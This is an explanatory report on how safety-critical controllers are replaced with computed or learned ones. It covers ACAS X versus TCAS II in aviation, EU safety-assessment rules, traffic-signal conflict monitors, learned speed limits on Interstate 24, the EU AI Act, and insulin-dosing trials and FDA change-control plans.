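The deployed controller in the air is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which warns pilots when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart and a collision may be less than a minute away. The US Congress decided that airliners needed such a system after mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986. By 2007, more than 25,000 aircraft carried it, according to *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007). *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that jet airliners now have about one mid-air collision every 650 million flight hours, a rate nearly a hundred times lower than in 1970. Better air traffic control and training also contributed to this improvement, but any replacement for TCAS II still had to match a very good safety record.

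TCAS II assumes that both aircraft will keep flying in a straight line. If they would soon pass too close to each other, it projects what would happen if the pilot climbed or descended, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then issues the mildest instruction, called a resolution advisory, that gives enough. Many more rules cover sensor errors, a second intruding aircraft, and strengthening or reversing an advisory.

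These rules fail in some situations their designers did not foresee. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS issued an advisory to climb to one crew and an advisory to descend to the other. The first crew descended instead because an air traffic controller had told them to, and TCAS did not reverse the other crew's advisory. TCAS also issues unnecessary alerts. SKYbrary (2023), an aviation safety website, describes aircraft on parallel approaches that received advisories although they were about 600 feet apart vertically and one nautical mile apart horizontally. Some crews had to abandon their landing.

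Engineers could patch such cases, as they did after Überlingen. But changing one rule can affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict, so even a small change to TCAS needs extensive analysis. Katz and colleagues give this as a reason researchers looked for another way to design the system.

#### How a computer works out the policy

The replacement is ACAS X, which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed with other organisations for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains the method. The engineers model collision avoidance as a Markov decision process, the framework that reinforcement learning uses, but with costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise. A state describes the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and an action is an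 advisory or no advisory. The transition probabilities describe how pilots and aircraft are likely to behave over the next second. A near collision has a very high cost, an advisory has a low one, and reversing or strengthening an advisory adds a further cost.

Dynamic programming then solves the problem backwards, starting from the moment when the aircraft are closest. At that moment the cost of every state is known. For each state $s$ one step earlier, the program calculates the expected cost of each action $a$,

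$$Q(s,a)=c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost and $V(s')$ is the lowest expected cost from the next state onwards. It stores the results and moves back another step.

A small example shows how this produces both timely alerts and fewer unnecessary ones. Suppose altitude is divided into blocks, and a near collision happens if both aircraft end up in the same block. A near collision carries a penalty of 1,000, and each step with an advisory carries a penalty of 10. Without an advisory, the aircraft stays in its block with probability 80% and drifts up or down one block with probability 10% each. With a climb advisory, it rises one block with probability 70%, rises two with probability 10%, and stays in its block with probability 20%. The table shows the expected penalties when both aircraft are at the same altitude.

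| Steps before closest approach | No advisory now | Climb advisory now | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 210 | Climb |
| 2 | 170 | 59 | Climb |
| 3 | 49.6 | 30.3 | Climb |
| 4 | 26.9 | 25.4 | Climb |
| 5 | 23.1 | 25.0 | No advisory |

In the last step, staying silent has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 1,000 = 800, while advising a climb has one of 10 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 210. With five steps left, waiting has the lower expected penalty, because the aircraft may drift apart on their own and there is still time to alert the pilot later. The decision to wait follows from the penalties and probabilities, not from a hand-written rule, and a higher penalty for advisories would make the system wait longer.

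The real problem may need 10 million states. In 2012, an ordinary desktop computer could solve it in about ten minutes, producing a table of about 300 megabytes. On board, the system updates its estimate of the situation every second. Because the sensors are imperfect, this estimate assigns a probability $b(s)$ to each possible state $s$. The system then issues the advisory $a$ with the lowest average cost, $\sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a)$.

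#### Why this was easier to assure than a learned policy

A program calculated the ACAS X policy from a model written by engineers, rather than learning it by trial and error. The program used dynamic programming, which evaluates every state in the table, including states that almost never occur. The policy is therefore the best one for that model, apart from errors caused by dividing altitude, speed and time into steps. A reinforcement learning program trains only on the states it visits, and its policy may be poor in the others.

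The table also doesn't change in flight. The authorities can standardise and certify one table for every manufacturer, and they can update it by computing and uploading a new table rather than rewriting code. Repeating the calculation with the same inputs gives the same table, while two training runs of a neural network can produce different policies. This approach is practical only if a few numbers can describe the situation, as they can for an encounter between two aircraft but not for the camera images that a self-driving car receives.

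A policy that is optimal in the model can still perform badly in flight. An early version of the model assumed that pilots always respond to advisories in the same way. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer point out that safety can suffer when pilots respond differently, and they build that uncertainty into the model. The testers of ACAS X therefore needed evidence that did not come from the model used to compute the table.

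#### Thirty billion simulated hours

The FAA planned a first flight test for 2013. Flight tests can show that the sensors work and that pilots can follow the advisories, but they cannot measure collision risk because mid-air collisions are too rare. The world's jet airliners fly about 75 million hours a year and, at the present rate, have one mid-air collision in almost nine years.

The main evidence for Europe comes from simulation. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compares TCAS II with ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large aircraft. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, used more than 12 million flight hours of radar recordings to build an encounter model, which describes statistically how aircraft come close to each other, including their altitudes, speeds and rates of climb. The model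 can generate any number of new encounters with a similar mix. The simulated encounters were equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, or 400 years of the world's jet traffic.

Some of the pilots in the recordings had been following TCAS advisories, so simulating a new system on those tracks would have tested it on conflicts that TCAS had partly resolved. EUROCONTROL therefore removed the effect of an advisory wherever the radar data showed one. Anyone who tests a replacement on records from an existing controller faces a similar problem.

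Testers usually measure safety by the risk ratio,

$$R=\frac{P(\text{near mid-air collision with the system})}{P(\text{near mid-air collision without it})}.$$

A near mid-air collision usually means that two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If 1,000 encounters would end in near collisions without the system and 50 do with it, the risk ratio is 0.05. The 50 include any near collisions that the system itself causes, for example by telling a pilot to climb into another aircraft's path. A system could lower its risk ratio by alerting constantly, so testers also count how many advisories it gives and how many are unnecessary. EUROCONTROL took its measures largely from European acceptability criteria of 2015, so the main tests were known seven years before the results.

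ACAS Xa did better on the most important measures. Its safety benefit was 16 to 24% greater when pilots followed their advisories and about 47% greater when one of the two pilots did not, as at Überlingen. It also issued about 60% fewer advisories. TCAS II did better on others:

| Measure | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Very close encounters that triggered an advisory | 97% | 85% |
| Advisories to slowly climbing or descending aircraft that were about to level off 1,000 feet from another | 1 | 6 |
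| Encounters with one equipped aircraft in which the pilot got less than five seconds' warning before an advisory | 71 | 104 |

When both aircraft had a system and were flying between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS II was also safer. EUROCONTROL put this difference at about a tenth of the overall gain and recommended accepting ACAS Xa. ACAS Xa would have failed a rule requiring it to be no worse at every altitude, even though it makes flying safer overall. The very close encounters without an advisory occurred only when the aircraft were approaching each other very slowly, and the simulations showed no harm to safety. Pilots still need to know about them, so EUROCONTROL asked for a warning in the training material.

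The standard simulations may make ACAS Xa look somewhat safer than it is. Simulations that randomly vary sensor errors and pilots' reactions often give higher probabilities of a near collision, and the increase is larger for ACAS Xa than for TCAS II. The encounter model describes traffic from 2015 to 2018, and EUROCONTROL recommended monitoring ACAS Xa in service because future traffic may contain risks that the model does not.

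#### Standards and approval

ACAS Xa, the replacement for TCAS II, has the same antennas, displays and range of advisories, according to SKYbrary, so pilots have little to relearn and the assessment could concentrate on the new logic. The two systems can also coordinate, which allows airlines to replace TCAS II gradually.

EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aircraft electronics, published the technical standard for ACAS Xa in October 2018. It issued a revision less than a year later, partly to correct problems found when manufacturers first built the system, according to *ED-256 Ch. 1*. Even a policy stored as a finished table can go wrong when a manufacturer builds it into a product. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, added ACAS X to its international standards from November 2022.

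The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) now requires turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5.7 tonnes or may carry more than 19 passengers to have either TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, said in its draft that ACAS Xa was the only version of ACAS X shown to be equivalent to TCAS II in European airspace. Versions for drones use other manoeuvres, such as turns, and need separate evidence. None of them was approved for European airspace in April 2025, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025).

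### Changing an air traffic system on the ground

A separate EU law, Regulation 2017/373, requires organisations that control air traffic to carry out a safety assessment whenever they change their "functional system", which includes people and procedures as well as equipment. A control centre would therefore have to carry out an assessment if it replaced the program that spaces out arriving aircraft with a learned one.

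Under the older rules, these organisations only had to meet absolute safety targets. Since January 2020, they have also had to consider whether the change makes things worse. For each change, they choose safety criteria, which are the measurable conditions that the changed system has to meet. Plateaux (2020), in *L’application du règlement d’exécution (UE) 2017/373 IR ATM/ANS*, a note from the French civil aviation authority, sets out what the regulation demands of these criteria:

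- They must suit the specific change.
- Meeting them must predict that the system will be "as safe as it was before".
- Together, they must ensure that the change creates no unacceptable risk to the service.
- They must support improvements in safety wherever these are reasonably practicable.

The second condition has two exceptions, and the organisation has to argue for either one. Safety may fall temporarily if a later improvement will make up for it, or permanently if the change has other benefits.

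Suppose a control centre's safety plan sets a limit of 5 serious losses of separation per million flights, and the current rate is 3. A learned arrival program would raise the rate to 3.3 but save every flight two minutes of circling. The centre could argue that the time saved justifies the small increase, since the rate stays well below the limit. France's GAME principle for driverless buses makes no exception for benefits unrelated to safety.

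Air traffic organisations objected to the phrase "as safe as before" while EASA was drafting the regulation. They said no existing method could measure safety levels objectively, and the French organisation called the idea academic. EASA kept the phrase but allows several ways of meeting it. The safety criteria can be based on the difference the change makes, a comparison with a similar system, or the total risk afterwards. They can also use measures related to risk, such as the number of times aircraft come too close to each other, instead of accident rates.

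According to Plateaux, a purely relative argument may be enough in simple cases, if the change brings no new risks and the old system was safe enough. If the change brings new risks, or nobody has described the old system's safety well, the organisation will probably need an absolute argument as well. This would affect most learned controllers, because they can fail in ways the old program could not, and a comparison based on the old program's known failures would miss these.

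### Traffic signals and their conflict monitors

American signal cabinets contain a separate device, the conflict monitor, that detects when crossing roads both have green, because drivers are unlikely to realise the danger themselves. It measures the voltages on the wires to the lamps, so it checks what the signal is showing rather than what the controller commanded. A technician sets it up with a list of movements that may have green together. If any other pair has green at the same time for about half a second, the monitor disconnects the controller and sets the signals to flash until someone has inspected the junction. Newer models also respond if a yellow light is too short or an approach has no light.

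The monitor works the same way whether the controller is a clock, a set of rules or a neural network. A programming error could disable the mask that Kwesiga and colleagues use to prevent conflicting greens, but the monitor is a separate device with different software, so the same error is unlikely to disable both. The claim that a learned signal controller will not show conflicting greens for more than a moment can therefore rest mainly on the monitor, which engineers can test without knowing anything about the policy.

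The monitor does not protect against delays. Suppose 300 cars an hour arrive on a side road and a learned policy gives the road enough green time for only 200. The queue grows by 100 cars, or about 700 metres, every hour and may block the next junction. The monitor does nothing because every green is legal. It also does not respond to dangers that arise from legal timings, such as drivers who run a red light after waiting ten minutes. A learned policy therefore needs a maximum green time, like the one in an actuated signal.

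#### Evidence for learned signals

Published field trials that compare a learned signal with a working actuated one seem to be rare. Kwesiga and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that several problems had to be solved before learned signals would be ready for use on real roads. One is that many researchers simplify the task, for example by letting the policy choose among only a few phases or by fixing the order of the phases. Real American controllers commonly handle eight movements in two parallel sequences ("rings"), and both sequences must reach a common point (a "barrier") before the crossing road gets a green light.

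*Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) identifies two further obstacles. A controller has to cope with traffic levels it never met in training, and it should work on a new road network without being retrained from scratch. The paper tests the first requirement using capacity regions, the sets of traffic levels that controllers can handle without queues growing indefinitely. This is a useful addition to average delay because a policy can do well in normal traffic and still break down at a level the old signal could handle.

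A city could check simulated savings in delay, such as those that Alsaqabi reported, on the street fairly quickly, because every car contributes to the average delay, while serious crashes are rare. Suppose the average delay at a junction is 40 seconds and typically varies by 4 seconds from week to week. If the city alternates between the two controllers at random and accepts a margin of 4 seconds, it needs about

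$$\frac{2\,(1.645+0.842)^2\times4^2}{4^2}\approx12.4$$

weeks with each, or half a year in total, for an 80% chance of showing that an equally good learned signal is no worse. That trial would say almost nothing about crashes.

### Speed limits on Interstate 24

The learned speed limits on Interstate 24 near Nashville come closer to a field comparison, because a rule-based algorithm previously set the limits there. Signs on 67 gantries above the road now show the learned limits. They are meant to slow drivers before they reach a traffic jam, since drivers who arrive at full speed can crash into the last cars in it.

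Zhang and colleagues trained the policy in a traffic simulator, on a seven-mile stretch with eight gantries and a busy slip road that caused jams. They assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs. Every 30 seconds, each gantry sets a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph, based on the speed and density of traffic at two nearby sensors and the limit planned for the next gantry down the road. This is called multi-agent reinforcement learning because each gantry sets its own limit, although all of them use the same policy. The reward penalises high limits in congested traffic, encourages gradual steps, and favours high limits when the road is clear. The policy was then used on the full 17 miles without retraining. The team's earlier report, *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024), found that the policy worked well despite the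 differences between the simulator and the road.

After the mask has removed any limit more than 10 mph above the next gantry's, further safety guards correct the policy's output. One moves certain limits closer to the actual speed of traffic, another enforces the legal maximum for that stretch, and a third removes isolated peaks, so that 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 50, 50. The traffic centre's own software then checks that the limits break no rules before displaying them.

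#### How often did the policy decide?

Zhang and colleagues report that the learned policy operated without correction "up to 98% of the time". This figure excludes twelve gantries where the legal maximum is below 70 mph, which the policy had not been trained for. With them included, the share was 81% westbound and 87% eastbound. Quiet hours also raise the figure, because the correct limit on an empty road is nearly always 70 mph. In the eastbound rush hour, when the choice of limit matters most, the guards corrected about 13% of decisions even with those twelve gantries excluded. The system on the road is therefore the policy plus its guards, and the results below are for the two together.

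#### Warnings

Zhang and colleagues compared the two algorithms on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. The learned policy controlled the signs, while the rule-based one received the same sensor data without affecting them. The sign should have shown 30 whenever traffic before the next gantry was slower than 30 mph. The learned policy missed 11.4% of these warnings and the rules missed 25.6%. False warnings were about equally rare, at 1.6% and 1.7%. The learned policy also reacted to unexpected jams in less than a minute on average, while the rules took just over two minutes.

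This is good evidence that the learned policy gives better warnings, since both algorithms saw the same traffic. But the data from those mornings covered only about four miles of road in one direction, and the limits that the learned policy set had partly shaped the traffic. The policy's success rate appeared to be 98.0% when the researchers judged the warnings with the same roadside radars that feed the policy, but 88.6% when they used 276 cameras that follow individual vehicles. Testing a controller with its own sensors can hide its mistakes, because anything the sensors miss is left out of both the decision and the test.

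#### Crashes

The crash figures do not show whether the learned policy is safer than the rules. They compare the year before June 2023, when the signs went live, with the year after. The rule-based algorithm controlled the signs for more than eight months of the second year, and the learned policy for fewer than four.

| Crashes per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the signs showed, or would have shown, a reduced limit | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
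| At other times | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

The paper's abstract gives a 26% reduction in the crash rate, which seems to be the sum of the 14% fall and the 12% rise. Dividing one ratio by the other, $0.859/1.123\approx0.76$, gives a 24% reduction relative to the change when the signs were inactive, with a 95% interval of 2% to 41% if crashes are independent. The total number of crashes hardly changed, although traffic grew by 6.6%. Secondary crashes, which happen in the disruption caused by an earlier crash, fell from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. The signs probably helped, but Zhang and colleagues call these results preliminary.

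At 15.8 relevant crashes a month, directly comparing crashes under the two algorithms would take about 16 months with each to show non-inferiority with a margin of 25%, and about seven years with each for a margin of 10%. In practice, Tennessee has to rely on warnings as a surrogate measure. This surrogate is more convincing than hard braking is for cars, because the cameras show where traffic was slow, whether or not the controller detected it. It still depends on drivers slowing down when they see the sign.

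### What the EU AI Act requires on the roads

The EU's AI Act of 2024 counts AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. Makers of these systems must manage risks throughout each system's life, use suitable training data and keep technical documentation. They must also design the systems to record events automatically, allow human oversight, and be accurate and robust enough for their purpose. Makers can check that these systems comply without using an outside body.

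An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in lifts and other products that fall under certain EU product safety laws, the new date is 2 August 2028. Cars have their own type-approval law, so the high-risk duties don't apply to them directly.

The Act leaves unclear which learned traffic controllers are safety components. Its definition includes components whose failure endangers people, which could cover almost any signal program. But its introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect people or property and are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A policy that warns drivers of a jam fits this description well, but a signal-timing policy fits less well because the signal cannot work without some timing program and the conflict monitor provides the main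 protection.

The Act requires only that a new controller's remaining risk be acceptable, not that the controller be as good as the old one. A learned signal could therefore comply and still be worse than the signal it replaces, so a city that wants an equally good one has to ask for that in the contract.

The Act allows some learning in service. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the maker has fixed in advance, assessed at the start and documented do not count as substantial. For example, a maker could state that its signals will adjust their green times every month from detector data, within given limits and after passing given tests. Later extending the policy to control pedestrian crossings would probably fall outside the plan. This is more flexible than the type-approval rules for cars, but the maker has to predict how the controller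 will perform after changes it has not yet made.

Makers of systems that keep learning must also guard against feedback loops, in which a system's earlier outputs distort what it learns next. If a signal gives a side street too little green time, motorists may switch to other routes. The signal's detectors then count fewer cars on that street, and the next update could cut its green time further.

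## How are controllers replaced in medicine?

Doctors can often assign people at random to a new controller or the current one, which road and aviation authorities can rarely do. Insulin dosing suits such trials well because a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes. A trial of about 150 patients can show within a week whether a new dosing program controls glucose roughly as well as the old one. Severe low blood sugar, which can cause seizures and death, is too rare for a trial of that size to provide much evidence about it.

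### Randomised trials and genuine uncertainty

Random assignment matters here because doctors might otherwise use a new dosing program mostly for healthier patients. A randomized trial is ethical only if experts are uncertain which treatment is better, a condition called clinical equipoise. An individual doctor may have a preference, as long as informed colleagues disagree. Before the first patient takes part, developers therefore need some evidence that a learned controller could plausibly be as good as current care. This evidence may come from simulations and hospital records, which researchers have used to evaluate learned policies for treating sepsis. Equipoise also prohibits researchers from making their product look good by giving the control group a treatment that has clearly proved worse than another. Patients must also consent to take part.

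#### A dosing program against senior doctors

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, mentioned earlier, in which physicians adopted 98.9% of a program's insulin recommendations. The trial lasted five days and involved 149 patients with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes at three hospitals in Shanghai. The program recommended doses for 75 of them, and endocrinologists with more than ten years of experience set the doses for the other 74.

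The main endpoint was time in range, the share of the day when glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The researchers measured it with sensors whose readings neither the patients nor the doctors could use. They decided beforehand to accept a shortfall of up to 6 percentage points, or 86 minutes a day.

Time in range was 76.4% with the program and 73.6% with the endocrinologists. The adjusted difference was 2.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The lower limit is above −6, so the program met the 6-point non-inferiority margin, and it would also have met a 3-point margin. Ying and colleagues suggest that the program's results are "possibly better", but the trial does not show this because the interval includes zero.

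The trial was too small because its planners underestimated how much time in range would vary between patients. They assumed a standard deviation of 12 points, but it was about 16.6. With that much variation, the trial had about a 58% chance of success if the program and the doctors were equally good, instead of the planned 80%.

Unlike an ordinary trial, a non-inferiority trial is easier to pass if many patients don't receive their assigned treatment, because the two groups become more alike. Ying and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the 68 patients in each group who followed the protocol, and got a similar result.

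Neither group had an episode of severe low blood sugar. But observing 75 patients for five days gives only about one patient-year of data, so by the rule of three the program could still cause almost three severe episodes per patient per year. The patients also ate standard hospital meals, and the trial excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease. The trial provides good evidence that the program works under a doctor's supervision on a specialised ward, but much weaker evidence for using it at home or in intensive care.

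#### RL-DITR

Ying and colleagues do not describe their program as reinforcement learning (RL), but a partly overlapping team had tested an RL system, RL-DITR, two years earlier. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* describes how its developers used the records of 12,981 hospital patients to train a model that predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to insulin. The dosing policy then learned by trial and error, with this model as a simulated patient. A second training signal rewarded agreement with the doctors' actual doses, to keep the policy within a reasonable range.

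The developers tested RL-DITR in stages. First they compared its doses and those of 15 physicians with an expert panel's doses in 40 past cases. The mean error was 1.18 units for RL-DITR, 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for those with intermediate experience and 0.95 for senior ones. Endocrinologists then judged its recommendations at the bedside for 20 patients. Finally, physicians treated 16 patients for five days with doses based on its recommendations, 90.2% of which they adopted.

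Between the first and last day, mean glucose fell from about 200 to 155 mg/dL and time in range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time below 70 mg/dL hardly changed. But the trial had no comparison group, and patients admitted because of poor glucose control are likely to improve anyway when a hospital plans their meals and adjusts their insulin every day. Doctors could use the system for five days without obvious harm, but the trial doesn't show whether it doses better than they do.

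### Automated insulin pumps

Insulin pumps are a harder test for a learned controller because they give insulin without a doctor confirming each dose, and because the existing algorithms are good. Two of the best known are Tandem's Control-IQ and Insulet's Omnipod 5.

*Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial of a newer version, Control-IQ+, with 319 patients. Two-thirds switched to the automated pump, and the rest kept their existing insulin treatment and received a glucose sensor. After 13 weeks, HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over about three months, had fallen by 0.9 percentage points with the pump and 0.3 points without it. The adjusted difference was 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 0.8.

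The evidence in type 1 diabetes is similar. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* combines six trials with 547 patients. Control-IQ increased the time patients' glucose stayed within a narrower range, 70 to 140 mg/dL, by about 10 percentage points, or 2.4 hours a day. The benefit varied considerably between trials.

Results like these make it hard to justify testing a learned pump controller only against ordinary injections. Patients who already have an automated pump need to know whether the new algorithm is at least as good as theirs.

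An hour of very low glucose reduces time in range by the same amount as an hour of moderately high glucose. Suppose a new controller raises time in range from 70% to 75% but raises time below 54 mg/dL from 0.3% to 1.0%. Patients would spend 72 more minutes a day in range and about 10 more minutes at a level that can impair thinking. A trial therefore needs a separate limit on low glucose, as well as counts of severe low-glucose episodes and of ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by too little insulin.

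#### Trials of learned pump controllers

Researchers have tested several neural networks in insulin pumps on patients, but most either copy a conventional algorithm or perform one task within it. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* reports a pilot trial in which the Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas, trained to copy a model predictive controller, did about as well as the original. AIDANET, whose developers shrank its network to 11 kilobytes, also imitates an earlier version of the system. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a trial in which six adults used AIDANET for one week and their own commercial pumps for another.

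*Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* (Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) used a network to detect unannounced meals and recommend an insulin dose. The network detected 83.3% of meals, on average 26 minutes after they began, and 16.6% of its detections were false. False detections matter more than missed meals, because insulin for a meal that nobody ate can cause dangerously low glucose, while a missed meal leads to high glucose for a few hours.

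The most direct test of RL in a pump is a trial described in CenterWatch's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*. It compares AIDANET with a version that adds an RL-trained component for giving meal-related insulin. According to TrialX, participants use ordinary AIDANET at home for a week, then attend a three-day hotel session before using the RL version at home. Tundra Space lists a planned enrolment of 16 and a planned completion date of July 2025. The trial was still recruiting in May 2025.

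| Learned component | Compared with | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a model predictive controller | The original controller | Pilot randomised crossover | Time in range 86.1% and 87.5%; time below 70 mg/dL 1.9% and 1.8% |
| AIDANET's compact network | Participants' commercial pumps | Randomised crossover, six adults, one week each | Mean glucose 161 and 168 mg/dL |
| Meal detector | Hybrid model predictive controller | Randomised crossover, four hours after meals | No significant difference in the overall rise in glucose |
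| RL-trained meal component | AIDANET without it | Randomised crossover, 16 planned | Recruiting in May 2025 |

In a crossover trial, each participant uses both controllers. This removes the large differences between people from the comparison, so the trial needs far fewer participants than one with separate groups. Six people are still too few to establish non-inferiority, and the AIDANET trial was not meant to. Its participants spent 67.7% of the time in the target glucose range without announcing meals, which is encouraging because most commercial pumps rely on users to enter their meals.

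Other RL controllers are further from use. Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025) say in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* that problems with safety and training efficiency have hindered the clinical application of these controllers. The review by Rodrigues and colleagues covers randomised trials up to July 2026 and does not list reinforcement learning among its types of system.

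### How the United States clears an insulin controller

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides medical devices into three classes. A new kind of device automatically starts in class III, the strictest, whatever its risk, and needs full premarket approval. If the risk is lower, the manufacturer can ask for a "De Novo" classification into class I or II. Other companies can then use the new device as a "predicate" for the 510(k) route to market, which requires them to show that their own device is "substantially equivalent" to it.

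A device with the same intended use as its predicate but different technology can pass this test if it is as safe and effective as the predicate and does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A neural network that closely copies an existing algorithm probably meets the second condition, but a policy that keeps learning inside the pump might not, because the FDA would have to ask how the policy could change after clearance.

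Tandem asked for a De Novo classification of Control-IQ in July 2019, and the FDA granted it that December. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets out the "special controls", the conditions that every later controller of this type must meet as well. Among other things, manufacturers must:

- provide clinical data that represent the intended patients and realistic use;
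- show that intended users can operate the device safely;
- keep treatment safe when the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump;
- trace every hazard to a control that they have tested in the final design;
- record the controller's commands, malfunctions and alarms;
- warn against use in children unless there is evidence that it is safe for them.

Omnipod 5 shows one way to meet the condition about lost contact. If the controller receives no sensor data for 20 minutes, it gives no more than a preprogrammed background dose, according to Innolitics, which publishes summaries of FDA clearances. FDA (2025) cleared the Omnipod 5 algorithm under the same regulation in December 2025.

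The special controls set no minimum time in range and no maximum rate of severe low blood sugar. They require clinical performance to be "appropriate, as determined by FDA", and may also require data collection after the product goes on sale. As a result, the agency can demand more evidence for an unusual design, and the required safety level depends largely on the choice of predicate.

#### Drift along a chain of comparisons

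Small losses can add up here too, because a device cleared as equivalent can become the predicate for the next one. The Control-IQ+ trial found an HbA1c benefit of 0.6 points. If each later device had to show in a trial that it was no more than 0.3 points worse than its predicate, two successive devices that were each worse by the full margin would cancel that benefit. This is unlikely to happen by chance, because each device would have only a 2.5% probability of passing.

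Smaller losses are harder to detect. If the trial is large enough to give an equally good device a 90% chance of passing, a device that is 0.1 points worse still has a 58% chance. Six such replacements in a row would also cancel the benefit. Statisticians call this accumulation of small losses "biocreep".

Many new devices are better than their predicates, so a long chain of predicates does not prove that devices have become worse. But patients can be seriously harmed when the comparisons involve little clinical evidence. DePuy's ASR XL metal hip implant reached the American market through the 510(k) route without a clinical trial of its own, and the company recalled it in 2010 after an unusually large number of patients needed a second operation.

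Insulin controllers are better protected because each one must meet the special controls, including the requirement for clinical data. The FDA could strengthen this protection by asking manufacturers to compare a new controller with the best one on sale, or with Control-IQ as first classified, as well as with the predicate they chose.

### Changes planned in advance

A manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to the FDA if it changes a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new submission. The EU AI Act has a similar allowance for planned changes.

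The FDA published its final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI in December 2024. The official notice, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024), states that the guidance is not binding and that manufacturers may use another approach if it satisfies the law. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the agency reissued the guidance in August 2025. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) has the same three parts.

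According to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), the description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes and the performance expected after each. It also states whether the manufacturer will install them manually or the device will update automatically.

The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The test data must be independent of the training data and come from several sites. The manufacturer must test each change separately and all the changes together.

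The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes, including the risk of bias against some patients. For each change, it compares the modified device with the unmodified one, and it also covers the cumulative effect of all the changes. This should limit drift, as long as the manufacturer keeps using the version the FDA first authorised as the reference.

A change made under a plan must keep the device within its intended use and, with some exceptions, within its indications, meaning the patients and conditions it is for. The FDA may allow a change for one device and refuse it for another. A manufacturer needs a new authorisation to alter the plan itself. If it releases an unauthorised change that departs from the plan, the FDA can treat the device as illegal and seize it.

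#### A worked example

Suppose a company sells an insulin pump controller that uses a frozen neural network and is cleared for adults with type 1 diabetes. Its authorised plan covers one modification, retraining the network once a year on data from consenting users. The sensor inputs, the maximum dose and the rule that stops insulin below a glucose level of 70 mg/dL must stay the same.

The protocol requires a crossover trial in which 56 adults use the old and new networks for two weeks each, in random order. If a person's time in range typically differs by 8 points between the two periods, 56 people are enough for an 80% chance of showing that an equally good new network is no more than 3 points worse than the old one. The company also replays recorded glucose data from five clinics through both networks and compares the doses.

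| Measure | Acceptance criterion | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in time in range | Lower 95% limit above −3 points | −2.6 points | Yes |
| Change in time below 54 mg/dL | Upper 95% limit below 0.20 points | 0.25 points | No |
| Doses when glucose is between 70 and 80 mg/dL | Never more than the old network's | Never more | Yes |

The company cannot release this network, however well it controls high glucose. Under the guidance, if the company cannot resolve a failure, it must record the failure and leave the modification out. If it can resolve the failure, it may release the update after testing it again. For example, if an investigation finds that the new network gives too much insulin after exercise, the company could add more exercise data, retrain and repeat the trial. It may also repeat the test if the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a faulty batch of sensors.

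Repeated testing raises the chance that a network passes by luck. A network whose effect on low glucose is exactly at the limit has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial, but a 7% chance of passing at least one of three. The FDA should therefore look at the number of attempts as well as the final result, and the company should use new test data each time.

The trial also covers only about two patient-years with the new network, far too little to measure severe low blood sugar. Suppose the company has 20,000 users, who have 0.1 severe episodes each per year. It could install the new network for 2,000 randomly chosen users and wait three months. If the two networks are equally safe, it would expect about 50 episodes in this group and 450 among the other users. Those counts would put the 95% upper limit on the ratio of the new network's rate to the old one's at about 1.28. The company could then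 decide whether to continue the rollout, with much better evidence than the trial alone provides.

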